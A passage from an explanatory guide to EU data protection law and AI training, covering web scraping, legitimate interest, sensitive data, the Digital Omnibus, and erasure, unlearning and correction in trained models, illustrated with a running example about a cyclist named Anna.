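| A chatbot answers a question about Anna | Providing the chatbot | Legitimate interest, as far as Anna is concerned |
| Anna tells the chatbot about her recovery | Providing the chatbot | Contract with Anna |
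| The chatbot company trains its next model on her conversation | Developing the next model | Legitimate interest with an opt-out, or consent |

Her post concerns her health, so each of these organisations also needs an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR. The developer can argue that Anna has manifestly made the information public. It could not make that argument if her brother had written the post.

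The health company's position is harder than the first developer's. It is looking for posts about heart disease, so it cannot say it collected health data by accident. It may also have to contact the people concerned. In an EDPB example, a provider fine-tunes a model on two years of discussions among 5,000 identifiable members of a closed group. The provider has their email addresses, so it must inform them individually. In another example, a developer that collects twenty years of posts without direct identifiers may publish a notice on its website instead.

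At the last step, the company already holds the conversation, which it collected to answer Anna's questions, so the compatibility test applies. Answering questions and training a model are fairly close purposes, but people tell a chatbot things they would not post on a forum, and a model might repeat them. The company can avoid the test by stating from the beginning that it will also use conversations for training. It still needs a legal basis for that purpose, and it cannot apply the statement to conversations from before it changed its policy. The EDPB's scraping guidelines don't cover data that an organisation collects through its own services.

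### Legitimate interest in three steps

The EDPB adopted its scraping guidelines as a draft on 7 July 2026, and its consultation page lists 30 October as the deadline for comments. They cover private companies that scrape the web to train generative AI or reuse datasets scraped by others. The EDPB rules out consent as a legal basis in most cases, and says that the lack of a robots.txt file, which tells crawlers what they may visit, does not count as consent. In practice, this leaves companies to rely on legitimate interest and meet its three conditions.

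The company must first have an interest that is lawful, precisely described and real. The EDPB has accepted developing a conversational agent or a fraud detection system as such an interest. If the uses of a general-purpose model are still undecided, the EDPB recommends that the company state the objective of the development, in particular whether it is commercial, public or scientific, and whether it is internal or external to the organisation. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* points out that the 2024 opinion had not dealt with this situation. The requirement is easy to meet, since wanting to sell a model to customers would be enough. This interest is the benefit the company hopes for, which is different from the purpose it has to specify under Article 5 of the GDPR.

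Next, the processing must be necessary, meaning that no equally effective but less intrusive method exists. According to the EDPB, narrowing the collection instead of scraping a wide part of the internet may be crucial here. The principle of data minimisation does not prohibit training on large volumes of data, but the company must assess what it needs before scraping starts. The guidelines list measures for this:

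- Before collection, the company should consider synthetic data, set precise criteria, map the data it expects to find, and filter out unnecessary categories such as bank transactions and locations.
- It should leave out websites that structurally contain such data, including social networks used mainly by minors, and websites that use robots.txt, ai.txt or CAPTCHAs to keep scrapers away.
- During collection, it should filter out data with a recognisable format, such as phone numbers and social security numbers.
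- Afterwards, where feasible, it should replace real data with synthetic data, or anonymise or pseudonymise them.

These measures would do little for Anna. A filter can recognise her phone number by its format, but linking a paragraph about surgery to the name below it takes a much more capable tool. The forum's operator decides whether the site has a robots.txt file. An article in The National Law Review criticises the EDPB for admitting such practical limits without always adjusting its requirements to them.

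The necessity test is also hard to enforce against broad data collection, because developers can argue that a model needs broad data to be general and that narrower data would therefore not be equally effective. An authority could hardly disprove this without training a second model for comparison. Filtering out phone numbers or medical forums does little harm to a model's performance, so the test can more easily force a company to adopt specific filters than to give up large-scale scraping.

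Finally, the interests of the people whose data is used must not outweigh the company's. The EDPB mentions people's control over their own data and the risk that they will censor themselves if they feel watched. A model connected to web search might also identify someone who wanted to write anonymously. Data about location, finances or minors weighs more heavily against the company.

Much depends on what people could reasonably expect. People can expect developers to use their posts if the platform is freely accessible and states that it permits scraping, but not if it blocks scrapers and states that it does not allow AI training. The EDPB also holds that a privacy notice alone does not make a use expected.

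If the balancing test goes against the company, it can add safeguards beyond those the law requires, such as an updated public list of scraped websites, time limits on the collection, removal of duplicate texts to reduce memorisation, or an unconditional opt-out. The EDPB gives two examples near the extremes. A company that collects voice recordings from the web to build a voice generator, without measures against misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interest. A company that builds a text model generally can, if it uses only freely accessible content that the people concerned have manifestly made public, respects copyright opt-outs, limits memorisation, helps people exercise their rights and names its sources.

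Few general-purpose models would fit the text example, because an ordinary web crawl contains news reports, court records and relatives' blogs, in which people appear without having published anything themselves. The guidelines leave the other models to a case-by-case assessment, which some authorities may apply strictly. PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026) mentions that the Dutch authority found in 2025 that most generative models fall short under current scraping practices.

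### Objecting before training and after it

Under Article 21 of the GDPR, people who object to processing based on legitimate interest must give grounds relating to their particular situation. If an objection arrives before training, the company can easily comply by deleting the text from the dataset. After training, the text has influenced the model's parameters, and the EDPB acknowledges that personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model". The company can still stop its chatbot from repeating the text and keep it out of the next model's training data. Since developers release new models every few months, a late objection is still useful, though it does not undo the earlier training.

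The EDPB suggests that companies voluntarily offer people a right to object in advance, without having to give reasons. It also proposes an opt-out list where people can give details that identify them on particular websites before scraping starts.

Few people would use such a list, because most would not know about it. Where developers may replace individual notices with a public one, Anna would have to look for each developer's privacy page. Objecting to one company does not remove her post from datasets that others have already copied. She may also not know that her brother wrote about her.

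The developer also has to find Anna's data. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company that cannot identify people in a dataset does not have to answer their requests for access, correction or erasure unless they supply information that makes identification possible. Article 11 does not list the right to object, so a developer cannot use it to ignore an objection. In practice, Anna will still have to give the developer more personal data, such as her username or a link, to have any removed.

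An opt-out works better on a platform where people have accounts, because the company can message its users and link each objection to an account. An opt-out works worst for people who appear in others' posts or on websites they have never visited.

### Sensitive data that nobody meant to collect

Even a developer with a legitimate interest needs an exception to process sensitive ("special category") data, and the Court of Justice has read the ban on processing such data broadly. In Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt (2023), it held that when a company collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. The exception for data that people have manifestly made public applies only if they chose to make the data public themselves. A web crawl will always contain some sensitive data that no exception covers. *The Digital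 Omnibus and AI* (ztfr.eu, 2026) notes that, on a strict reading, large-scale training would be permanently unlawful.

The EDPB looks for a solution in GC and Others, a September 2019 judgment about Google's search engine. Four people had asked Google to remove links to pages with sensitive information about them. The Court held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to a search engine, but only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Google had to act when a person asked it to remove a link from the results for their name, but it did not have to check every page on the web in advance.

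The EDPB says this reasoning can be relevant to AI training if the developer shows that four conditions are met. Its processing must have relevant similarities with a search engine's. It must process sensitive data only incidentally and residually, and never on purpose. It must be difficult or impossible to determine how much sensitive data the scrape contains. The developer must also do what is within its power to prevent the data from spreading, and the EDPB describes what that involves:

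- Before scraping, it must set precise criteria and filters to keep sensitive data out.
- After scraping, it must delete sensitive data immediately or as soon as it identifies them, including when a person gives a plausible indication that their data are sensitive.
- While developing the model, it must test how well the model resists attacks that extract data, and filter its output.
- Once the model is in use, it must keep monitoring what the model produces, and reinforce the filters if sensitive data appear. It should also consider unlearning, which means removing the influence of chosen data from a trained model, as techniques improve.

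The comparison with a search engine is weak in some respects. A search engine leads users to a page that someone else controls and can take down, while a developer makes its own copy and uses it to build a product. Google can also remove a link within minutes, but a developer cannot remove something its model has learned that quickly. The two are alike in that neither can read everything before collecting it, and neither wants the sensitive data for its own sake. The EDPB partly makes up for the differences by requiring developers to filter before anyone complains, which the Court did not require of Google. It does not say whether training a general-purpose model is similar enough to running a search engine to meet its own first condition, so a developer that relies on the judgment is taking a legal risk.

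### The Cologne ruling on Meta

A German court had already gone further than the EDPB. In April 2025, Meta announced that it would train its AI models on public posts and comments by adults on Facebook and Instagram in the EU, starting on 27 May. The consumer organisation of North Rhine-Westphalia, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction, which the court refused on 23 May.

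The court found that Meta pursued a legitimate interest and had no equally effective alternative, because training needs large amounts of data that nobody can reliably and completely anonymise. In weighing the interests, it accepted that the data would include sensitive data and information about third parties and minors, but it considered Meta's precautions sufficient. Meta used only public posts, which search engines could also find, and removed direct identifiers such as names and email addresses. It had informed users, who could object or set their posts to private. The court also noted that Ireland's authority, which supervises Meta, was not going to intervene.

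The court distinguished between sensitive data in users' own posts, which they had made public themselves, and sensitive data about other people. For data about other people, it relied on GC and Others and held that the ban on processing such data applies only once the person concerned asks Meta to remove it. The EDPB's draft is stricter because it requires filters before anyone asks for removal.

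Objections to the ruling concern its reasoning and its status:

- The people whom the court's reading of GC and Others is meant to protect are the least likely to use it. Someone whose illness appears in a friend's post may have no Facebook account and no notice from Meta.
- Removing names does not make a detailed story anonymous, especially if it comes with a photograph.
- Many users published their posts years before Meta announced its plans, so they could hardly have expected this use.
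- The privacy organisation noyb argued before the ruling that the Court of Justice had denied Meta a legitimate interest in using people's data for personalised advertising without consent, and that AI training is at least as intrusive.

The advertising argument is less convincing than the others, because advertising targets individuals according to their behaviour, while training uses posts in bulk to learn general patterns. The ruling has limited weight as a precedent because the court decided in urgent proceedings, after a summary examination and without referring questions to the Court of Justice. The consumer organisation had also argued that Meta was combining data from two platforms in breach of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. The judges disagreed, but said there was no case law on the point and no time to involve the Commission. The decision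 cannot be appealed, but it does not bind other courts, and a full trial could end differently.

The reasoning also depends on facts specific to Meta, which has accounts for its users and can notify them and offer them an objection form. A company that scrapes Anna's cycling forum can do none of this, so it would need other safeguards to succeed with the same argument.

### The proposal to write AI training into the GDPR

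The Commission proposed to settle the questions of legal basis and sensitive data in its Digital Omnibus of November 2025. A new Article 88c would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. A new exception in Article 9(2)(k) would cover sensitive data that end up in training sets.

According to ztfr.eu, Article 88c would have imposed duties of data minimisation and transparency and given people an unconditional right to object. It would not have created a new legal basis or a presumption in favour of AI, since companies would still have had to weigh their interests against people's rights. It would have left open whether people expect such training and how they can object once it is over. Nor would it have answered the purpose question, because it dealt with the legal basis and left the purpose requirement in Article 5 unchanged.

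The Council first rejected the clause and later reversed itself. In March 2026, Latvia objected that special rules for one technology undermine the GDPR's technological neutrality, the principle that the same rules apply whatever technology a company uses (Council of the EU, *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B*, 2026). Agence Europe (2026) reported in April that the governments' second compromise text explicitly opposed Article 88c. This went further than the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who had supported the clause with safeguards. By June, the law firm Noerr's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) found only a weaker version in a recital, an explanatory passage that lacks the binding force of an article.

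Ireland, which took over the Council presidency in July, put the clause back in its draft of 2 October. The governments approved it on 21 October as Article 88bis. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) describes the disagreement shortly before the vote. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia still objected on grounds of technological neutrality, and Spain wanted companies to keep having to justify their use of real data. Poland, Czechia, Sweden and Denmark wanted further changes to the GDPR. The draft now mentioned the right to object, which some governments had campaigned for. Germany voted against the whole package, but according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), it mainly criticised weak protection of trade secrets.

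The majority's reasons for changing its mind are less clear. Critics point to Ireland's role, since many of the companies that would benefit have their European headquarters there. The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026) describes protests outside a reception that Google hosted to mark the Irish presidency. That is a reason for suspicion, but the text still needed the support of a large majority of governments.

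Industry lawyers had argued for the clause. Noerr considered it important for investment in European AI infrastructure and called its removal the wrong signal. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticized the June text for moving most of the reform into recitals and EDPB guidance, giving regulators more influence. But not all business lawyers liked the Commission's approach. White cites an opinion piece by Lokke Moerel of the law firm Morrison & Foerster, who thinks the original proposals on AI training create more problems than they solve.

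Civil society groups condemned the October text. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls it a "digital expropriation" that would make nearly any processing lawful in the context of AI, including the processing of decades-old chats and posts. noyb also objects that the references to Article 21 and to the general duty to take appropriate measures add nothing, because both already apply. Cornelißen, by contrast, expects the balancing test to remain, because it is part of the legitimate interest provision that Article 88bis refers to.

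Cornelißen's reading is more plausible, since a company that relies on legitimate interest has to meet all its conditions. But if he is right, the clause gives companies less than its supporters hoped. Companies already rely on legitimate interest, and authorities and courts would still have to decide the difficult question of how to weigh companies' interests against people's rights. noyb has a stronger point about the safeguards. If the Council has replaced the Commission's unconditional right to object with the ordinary one, its text would protect people less than the proposal it once rejected. Authorities and courts might also treat the new article as a sign that legislators favour AI training, even if the wording of the test is unchanged.

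The exception for sensitive data changed less. The Commission's version would require companies to avoid collecting such data, erase any they find, and protect them if erasure takes disproportionate effort. The Council limited the exception to data that remain in the dataset incidentally and residually. According to ztfr.eu, the Council's mid-2026 draft allowed a company to skip erasure only if it was impossible or manifestly disproportionate, and required regular checks and documentation throughout the system's life. Cornelißen reports that under the October text, a company that cannot technically delete the data must keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

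This is close to what the EDPB has derived from GC and Others, so the practical duties would be similar with or without the exception. The exception would give developers more legal certainty, because they could rely on a written rule instead of arguing that their models resemble search engines. But people could no longer argue that incidental collection is forbidden. The exception would not help the health company in Anna's case, which collects posts about heart disease on purpose.

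The package's broader definition of scientific research could have made it easier for companies to reuse data they already hold, because the GDPR treats reuse for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if there are safeguards. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal of the new definition from the Council's text. But the Council's new Article 25a would treat pseudonymised data as non-personal for a recipient that cannot identify the people behind them. Cornelißen advises companies that buy pseudonymised training data to watch this provision. It would help little with forum posts, since someone can often find the author by searching for a sentence.

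Parliament has yet to take a position, so the final wording of both provisions is open. The two members in charge of the file disagree about its aim, according to Ströbele Romero. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, rejects any compromise on data protection, while Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party wants real deregulation and thinks Europe will never have leading technology companies without freer use of data. In early October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments to their joint draft.

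### No legal basis in the AI Act

The AI Act does not exempt developers from these questions. It regulates general-purpose models in detail, and according to Recital 105, training them requires vast amounts of text, images and other data. However, under Recital 63, the Act is not a legal ground for processing personal data unless it specifically provides otherwise. It does so only for narrow cases such as testing for bias, not for ordinary training.

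The AI Act helps with some of the practical problems. For example, signatories of the Code of Practice commit to following robots.txt as part of their copyright policy, and the EDPB wants scrapers to respect it for data protection reasons. A forum operator who sets up the file therefore helps protect both the copyright and the personal data in members' posts, but a member such as Anna cannot set it up herself.

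She might also learn that the provider scraped her forum from its public summary of training data, if the forum was large enough to be listed. But the provider only has to publish the summary by the time it places the model on the market, after training is over. If it published the list of websites before training began, she could object while deletion was still easy. The AI Act does not require this, and the EDPB only recommends an updated list as one possible safeguard.

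## Can a person have their data erased or corrected in a trained model?

A person can often get a developer to delete their data from its stored training sets and to keep its chatbot from mentioning them. Removing the data from a trained model is much harder, because the developer cannot look up where it is in the parameters. Retraining the model without the data is the most reliable method, but it costs too much to repeat for every request.

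### The rights and their exceptions

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people demand that a controller erase their data without undue delay, but only on certain grounds. For training data, the most useful grounds are that the company processed the data unlawfully, that it no longer needs them, or that the person has objected and the company has no overriding reason to continue. A developer scraped a forum post by Anna, the cyclist, about her heart surgery. Wanting the post erased isn't enough. She has to object to the processing, or argue that the developer had no legal basis for it or no exception covering her health data.

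Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected and incomplete data completed. It builds on the accuracy principle in Article 5, which requires a company to take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are inaccurate for the purpose they are used for. If a person disputes the accuracy of their data, Article 18 lets them require the company to store the data but not otherwise use them while it checks.

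A developer can refuse erasure on several grounds, none of which legislators wrote with AI in mind:

- Freedom of expression and information can justify keeping data. This protects a newspaper that reported on Anna's operation more clearly than a developer that copied the report for training.
- EU or national law may require the company to keep the data.
- Erasure may make scientific research or statistics impossible or seriously impair them. Deleting one person's data from billions of pages would hardly do that.
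- The company may need the data for legal claims. A developer facing a copyright lawsuit could keep a disputed dataset as evidence, but this would not entitle it to go on training with it.

The company can also reject manifestly unfounded or excessive requests, and ask for more information if it cannot identify the person in its data.

Article 17 contains no exception for requests that are difficult or expensive to fulfil. It mentions technology and cost only in requiring a company that has made data public to tell other companies about the request. Developers can reply that proportionality is a general principle of EU law and cite GC and Others. However, Google could comply with that judgment by removing a link.

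### One request about forty pages

Suppose Anna finds her name on forty pages that a developer scraped, including her own posts, race results, a local newspaper's report on her operation and her brother's blog. She asks the developer to delete everything. The outcome depends on where the data are:

| Place | What the developer can do | Legal result |
|---|---|---|
| Stored dataset | Delete the pages or the passages about Anna | Erasure of those copies |
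| Parameters | Retrain, attempt unlearning, or wait for the next model | Erasure if it retrains; otherwise disputed |
| Chatbot's answers | Filter out her name or certain facts about her | Less disclosure, but no erasure |
| Live web search | Stop using the pages to answer questions about her | Similar to removal from search results |

A developer has to find a person's data before it can delete it. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes a similar problem at OpenAI. In June 2023, a person asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data in its training sets, and later complained to the Dutch authority, which passed the case to Ireland. OpenAI explained that its training data was not indexed by person. It could search for a verified identifier, such as an email address, but this would miss other passages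 about the same person.

OpenAI searched for the complainant's email address and found nothing. It promised to filter their verified data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account. The complainant did not reply when the Irish authority asked whether this was enough, so the authority treated the complaint as settled. It signed the record in May 2025, almost two years after the original request.

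Anna can make the search easier by sending the forty web addresses. If the developer stores the source of each document, it can find those pages directly and can no longer argue that it cannot identify her. It may still miss copies on archive sites and posts in which other members quoted her. It has to keep the addresses on a blocklist, or its crawler may collect the same pages again. Article 19 requires it to notify anyone it has given the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, but other developers may have scraped the pages themselves.

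Deleting the pages doesn't change models already trained on them. If models contain no personal data, as the Hamburg DPA argues, the developer has nothing left to erase. If this model does contain Anna's data, the developer has only partly complied. To show that nobody could realistically extract her data from the model, the developer would have to test the model with that data, so it would need to keep the data a little longer.

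A developer asked to erase or correct a person's data will probably filter the model's answers and leave the pages containing that data out of the next model's training data. This is a sensible compromise if the developer also withdraws the old model. It works badly for open models, because the developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded or make those users apply its filter.

An output filter checks an answer before the user sees it. A crude filter also affects other people. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped whenever it was about to write certain names, including those of David Mayer and Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that an operator may have to keep the information it wants to suppress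 so that the filter can recognise it. Anna's entry on the filter's list would itself be personal data, although the company could justify keeping it as marketing firms justify their lists of people they must not contact.

When a chatbot searches the web, it may find the newspaper article while answering a user's question, even if the article was never in its training data. In Google Spain (2014), the Court of Justice held that people can ask a search engine to remove links to a page from the results for their name, even if the page is lawful and stays online. By the same reasoning, Anna could ask the company not to use the article for questions about her. The company would have to weigh her privacy against the public's interest in the article. She would probably succeed, because she is a private person and the article concerns her health. The chatbot could still use the article to answer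 a question about the hospital.

### How unlearning works

Researchers measure every other method against retraining from scratch. The developer removes the forty pages and trains a new model on everything else, so the pages cannot influence the new model's parameters. One training run can handle many people's requests, which is effectively what happens when a developer cleans its dataset before training its next model. The new model may still learn the same facts from copies that the developer missed.

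Some methods reduce the cost of retraining by preparing for deletion in advance. The developer divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. When Anna makes her request, the developer retrains only the models whose parts contained her pages. This gives the same guarantee about the deleted pages as full retraining, but Bogen and colleagues note that a developer cannot apply it to a model already trained in the ordinary way. It is also very expensive for models of this size.

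Most unlearning methods for language models instead adjust the parameters of the finished model. A typical procedure has five steps:

1. The developer collects the passages that it wants the model to forget, and a set of ordinary text that the model should still handle well.
2. It runs one of the unwanted passages through the model and calculates which small changes to the parameters would make the model better at predicting it.
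3. It makes the opposite changes, so that the model becomes worse at predicting the passage.
4. It alternates this with normal training on the ordinary text, to limit the damage to the model's other abilities.
5. It stops when the model no longer completes the unwanted passages, and tests its performance on other tasks.

Other methods train the model to answer that it doesn't know. Model editing rewrites the parameters that seem most involved in one particular fact. According to Bogen and colleagues, methods that adjust a finished model to change its answers suppress output rather than remove data. They make certain answers less likely, but the model may still produce them. They can also affect other facts, so an attempt to remove information about Anna's operation might change what the model says about her cycling club.

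### Can someone recover the data afterwards?

A model that no longer answers a question may still contain the answer. Patil, Hase and Bansal tested this in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023) by using model editing to delete individual facts from GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. They then tried to recover the facts by inspecting the model's intermediate calculations or rephrasing the question. They counted an attempt as successful if the deleted answer was on a short list of candidates, and succeeded up to 38% of the time.

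In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger made a model unlearn a group of facts, fine-tuned it on some of them, and tested it on the rest, which nobody could have guessed from the facts used in fine-tuning. For information from pre-training, the model regained 88% of the accuracy it had before unlearning. Fine-tuning a model on a few deleted facts about other people might therefore also bring back deleted facts about Anna.

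Deleted information can return without an attack. Many users of open models round the parameters to fewer digits, a step called quantisation, to run the model on cheaper hardware. Zhang and colleagues reported in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) that when the unlearning method also protected a model's other abilities, models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After rounding to four bits, they kept 83%, probably because such methods change the parameters only slightly and rounding cancels many of the changes. The 2026 experiments by Li and colleagues on email addresses are consistent with this, although their models had lost the addresses through further training rather than deliberate unlearning.

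These tests used much smaller models than those behind the leading chatbots, and the unlearning methods date from 2023 and 2024. Most of the attacks also require access to the parameters or a service for fine-tuning the model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could therefore combine unlearning with a filter and argue that extraction is unlikely, as the EDPB's test for anonymity requires. The developer of an open model would have more difficulty arguing this, since ordinary users might undo the unlearning just by making the model smaller.

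### Why removal and suppression meet different duties

Bogen and colleagues argue that people often treat unlearning as one remedy for two different problems. If Anna complains that a developer used her post without a legal basis, the developer can remove the post and retrain the model. A filter wouldn't solve this, because the developer would still be using what the model learned from her post. If she complains that a chatbot tells her neighbours about her heart condition, a filter deals with the disclosure directly.

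Removal alone might not protect Anna in the second case. If a user entered her age, town and racing history, a model that had learned from other patients' stories might correctly infer her condition even if its training data contained nothing about her. Anna may therefore need both remedies, and neither guarantees the result of the other.

According to Bogen and colleagues, the closest legal parallel to suppression is a 2019 Court of Justice judgment on removing links from Google's results. The court required Google to remove the links from the versions of its search engine for EU countries, but not necessarily to delete the information from its underlying storage. The parallel supports filters as a remedy for disclosure, though it doesn't show that a developer may keep using data it had no right to collect.

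The same disagreement appeared when the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) consulted on generative AI. According to the ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, developers mainly argued that retraining was impractical and that output filters should handle correction and erasure. Civil society groups argued that developers who cannot respect people's rights are acting unlawfully and must retrain their models. One large developer wanted the businesses that use its models to take the main responsibility. Anna would then have to contact every business that uses the model, or let the developer send them all her name.

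The ICO was not convinced that developers had solved the problem. Slaughter and May's *ICO Gen AI consultation response* reports that the regulator received no verifiable evidence of practical measures that enable people to exercise their rights. The ICO's *Generative AI fourth call for evidence* applies those rights to fine-tuning data, test data, the model's outputs and users' prompts as well as the original training set, so a filter could at most deal with part of a request.

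The EDPB leaves some room for filters in its July 2026 draft guidelines, at least for sensitive data that a developer scraped unintentionally. It suggests that unlearning could become an alternative to filters or retraining if it can one day guarantee deletion. This implies that the EDPB sees filters and retraining as the realistic options today, but it doesn't settle whether a filter is enough to comply with an erasure request under Article 17. Bogen and colleagues expect authorities to judge such measures by whether the effort was reasonable and how hard the data remains to extract. Under that approach, a filter that is enough for a race result could be inadequate for a medical history.

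### False statements about real people

A chatbot can also make a false statement about a person that no website has published. Its developer then has no faulty record to correct. The statement is still personal data, and even the Hamburg DPA accepts that the person can demand its correction.

ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer who founded noyb. According to Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024), he asked OpenAI to stop this and was told that it was impossible. OpenAI said it could block information on prompts containing his name, but that this would affect everything about him, not only the date. It also did not tell him which data had led to the wrong date or where they came from. noyb complained to the Austrian authority on 29 April 2024.

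The error in noyb's Norwegian complaint was far more serious. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025), Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The crime and sentence were invented, but the answer also included real details of his life. On 20 March 2025, noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority. It wanted OpenAI to erase the false accusation and train the model further so that it would stop making such errors.

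By then, OpenAI had updated ChatGPT to search the web for information about people, and it no longer repeated the accusation. noyb objected that the false information might still be in the model. This concern is reasonable, because searching the web does not change the model's parameters, and a user who turns off web search might get a different answer. But the case also shows that a person can get much of what they want from correction without anyone changing the model.

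Developers often point out that their chatbots predict likely words and carry warnings about mistakes. In May 2024, the EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce took the preliminary view that such warnings are useful but not enough to comply with the accuracy principle, because users are likely to take the answers as facts. The EDPB's 2026 draft holds that a model's output must meet the principle if the developer expects it to include personal data. The draft recommends that developers scrape reliable sources, record when they collected the data and check samples for factual errors.

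Those recommendations would help with an outdated address or an unreliable biography, but they would not have helped Holmen, because the murder story did not come from a bad source that OpenAI could have excluded. A developer can do more for people like him by training the model to decline to answer when it lacks information about a private person, or by requiring it to consult a source before it answers.

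Correcting a single date inside a model is harder than blocking an answer. Model editing could replace the date, but it carries the risks that the recovery tests revealed. The company could also give the chatbot the correct date whenever someone asks about Schrems, but it would then have to maintain a small file on him. Chiara (2025) notes that in 2023 Italy's data protection authority required a mechanism for correction and erasure as a condition of ChatGPT's return. OpenAI told the authority that correction was technically impossible at the time and offered to erase inaccurate information instead. This could leave a person to choose between a false answer and no answer, which is a poor substitute for the right to correction in Article 16.

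People also have to show that an answer is wrong. In TU and RE v Google (2022), a case about links to allegedly false articles, the Court of Justice required the people concerned to provide evidence they could reasonably be expected to find, but not a court judgment against the publisher. Under a similar rule for chatbots, Schrems could easily prove his date of birth with a passport. Holmen would have to prove that something never happened, although a developer with no source for a murder conviction could hardly demand much evidence.

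Neither complaint has led to a decision. The timeline in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that the Austrian authority attempted conciliation in May 2024 and concluded in September that it could not decide the case alone. Ireland's authority had passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit by January 2025. noyb's case list, *Artificial Intelligence*, still showed the complaint as pending in October 2026. The Norwegian complaint also moved to Ireland, and noyb listed it as pending in November.

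Authorities have been slow with older cases too. Poland's authority opened an investigation in 2023, after the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained about invented details of his life. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) found in March 2026 that no final decision about ChatGPT's launch period survived anywhere in Europe, after a court in Rome had annulled the only one. It suggests that several national investigations may have been absorbed or frozen because of OpenAI's establishment in Ireland. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report on its supervision of AI companies, has chapters on the right to object and data minimisation, but none on erasure or accuracy.

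### When could an authority order a company to delete a model?

A data protection authority may order a company to erase unlawfully processed data even if nobody has requested it, though carrying out the order may be technically complex for AI models (Velli, 2024). The Court of Justice confirmed this power in March 2024, in a case about a Budapest district that had collected residents' data to distribute pandemic aid. Under the EDPB's 2024 opinion, authorities may order the erasure of a whole model if this is proportionate. Each authority decides when that is the case.

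The US Federal Trade Commission has already required smaller companies to delete models. In 2021, it settled with Everalbum, which had used pictures from its photo app's customers to develop face recognition. The company had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with those pictures. This was a comparatively easy case, because the models had one main function and the company should not have used the pictures that way.

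Deleting a model is easiest to justify when unlawful data make up most of its training set and no milder measure would stop the harm. A model trained without permission on an actress's recordings to imitate her voice would be an obvious candidate. The authority could order the company that fine-tuned an assistant on heart patients' posts to delete the fine-tuned version, and let it return to the original model.

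Anna's request alone could not justify deleting a general-purpose model. Bogen and colleagues describe a reading of Article 17 that would allow this as extreme and over-broad, because the model has also learned from the data of at least thousands of other people. It is harder to say what should happen if a developer had no valid legal basis for any of its scraping. The infringement would then affect most of the model, but immediate deletion could harm the businesses and public bodies that rely on it.

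An authority could address this by setting a date by which the developer must withdraw the model and replace it with a lawfully trained one. Until then, it could restrict some uses or require stronger filters. Developers retire their models fairly quickly, so such an order would burden them less than it seems, provided they can assemble a lawful dataset. If they can't, the order would in effect ban their business, and a court would probably look closely at whether it was proportionate. For an open model, an order against the developer would not remove the copies that other people hold.

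### Does the AI Act require a company to keep what Anna wants deleted?

The AI Act does not give people a right to have their personal data erased or corrected, but it requires model providers to keep their technical documentation up to date. Signatories of the Code of Practice also commit to keeping earlier versions of this documentation for ten years after the model's release. A provider might therefore tell Anna that it has to keep her forty pages to comply with the AI Act.

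The AI Act's documentation rules do not entitle a provider to refuse to erase ordinary training data. Article 17 of the GDPR lets a company refuse erasure if a law requires it to process the data, but the AI Act does not require it to store the training set. Annex XI of the Act requires a description of the data, including their type and origin, the number of data points and how the provider obtained, selected and cleaned them. A provider can record that it used three billion pages from a web archive without keeping any particular page, and that record remains accurate if the provider later erases forty of them.

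A real conflict could arise in a few situations. For example, the provider of a model with systemic risk must document and report serious incidents. If the chatbot's statements about Anna contributed to one, the provider might have to keep a record of them. It could then refuse to erase that record for as long as the duty requires, but it could not use the exception to keep her data for training.

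Providers of high-risk systems must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and these may contain names. The AI Act makes this period subject to data protection law, so a provider cannot assume that it must always keep a log despite an erasure request. The AI Office can also ask a model provider for additional information. A provider that has received a request from the Office should not delete the requested information before it answers, but it should not keep everything just because the Office might ask.

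The more difficult conflict is within the GDPR. If a developer deletes its whole training set soon after training, it stores less personal data, as the GDPR's storage limitation principle requires. But it then can't check whether Anna's pages were in the set or retrain the same model without them. To be able to do both, it would have to keep the data of millions of people who have made no request. It could reduce the risk by restricting access to the archive and using it only for checks and deletion requests, but it would still have to justify how long it keeps the data.

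## When do the rules on automated decisions apply to a general-purpose model?

When a business uses a model to decide whether Anna gets a job, a loan or a flat, Article 22 of the GDPR restricts the decision if no person is really involved in it. The article binds whoever makes the decision, which is rarely the company that built the model. The AI Act will add duties for suppliers and users of decision tools, but only for listed high-risk uses and mostly from December 2027.

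### What Article 22 restricts

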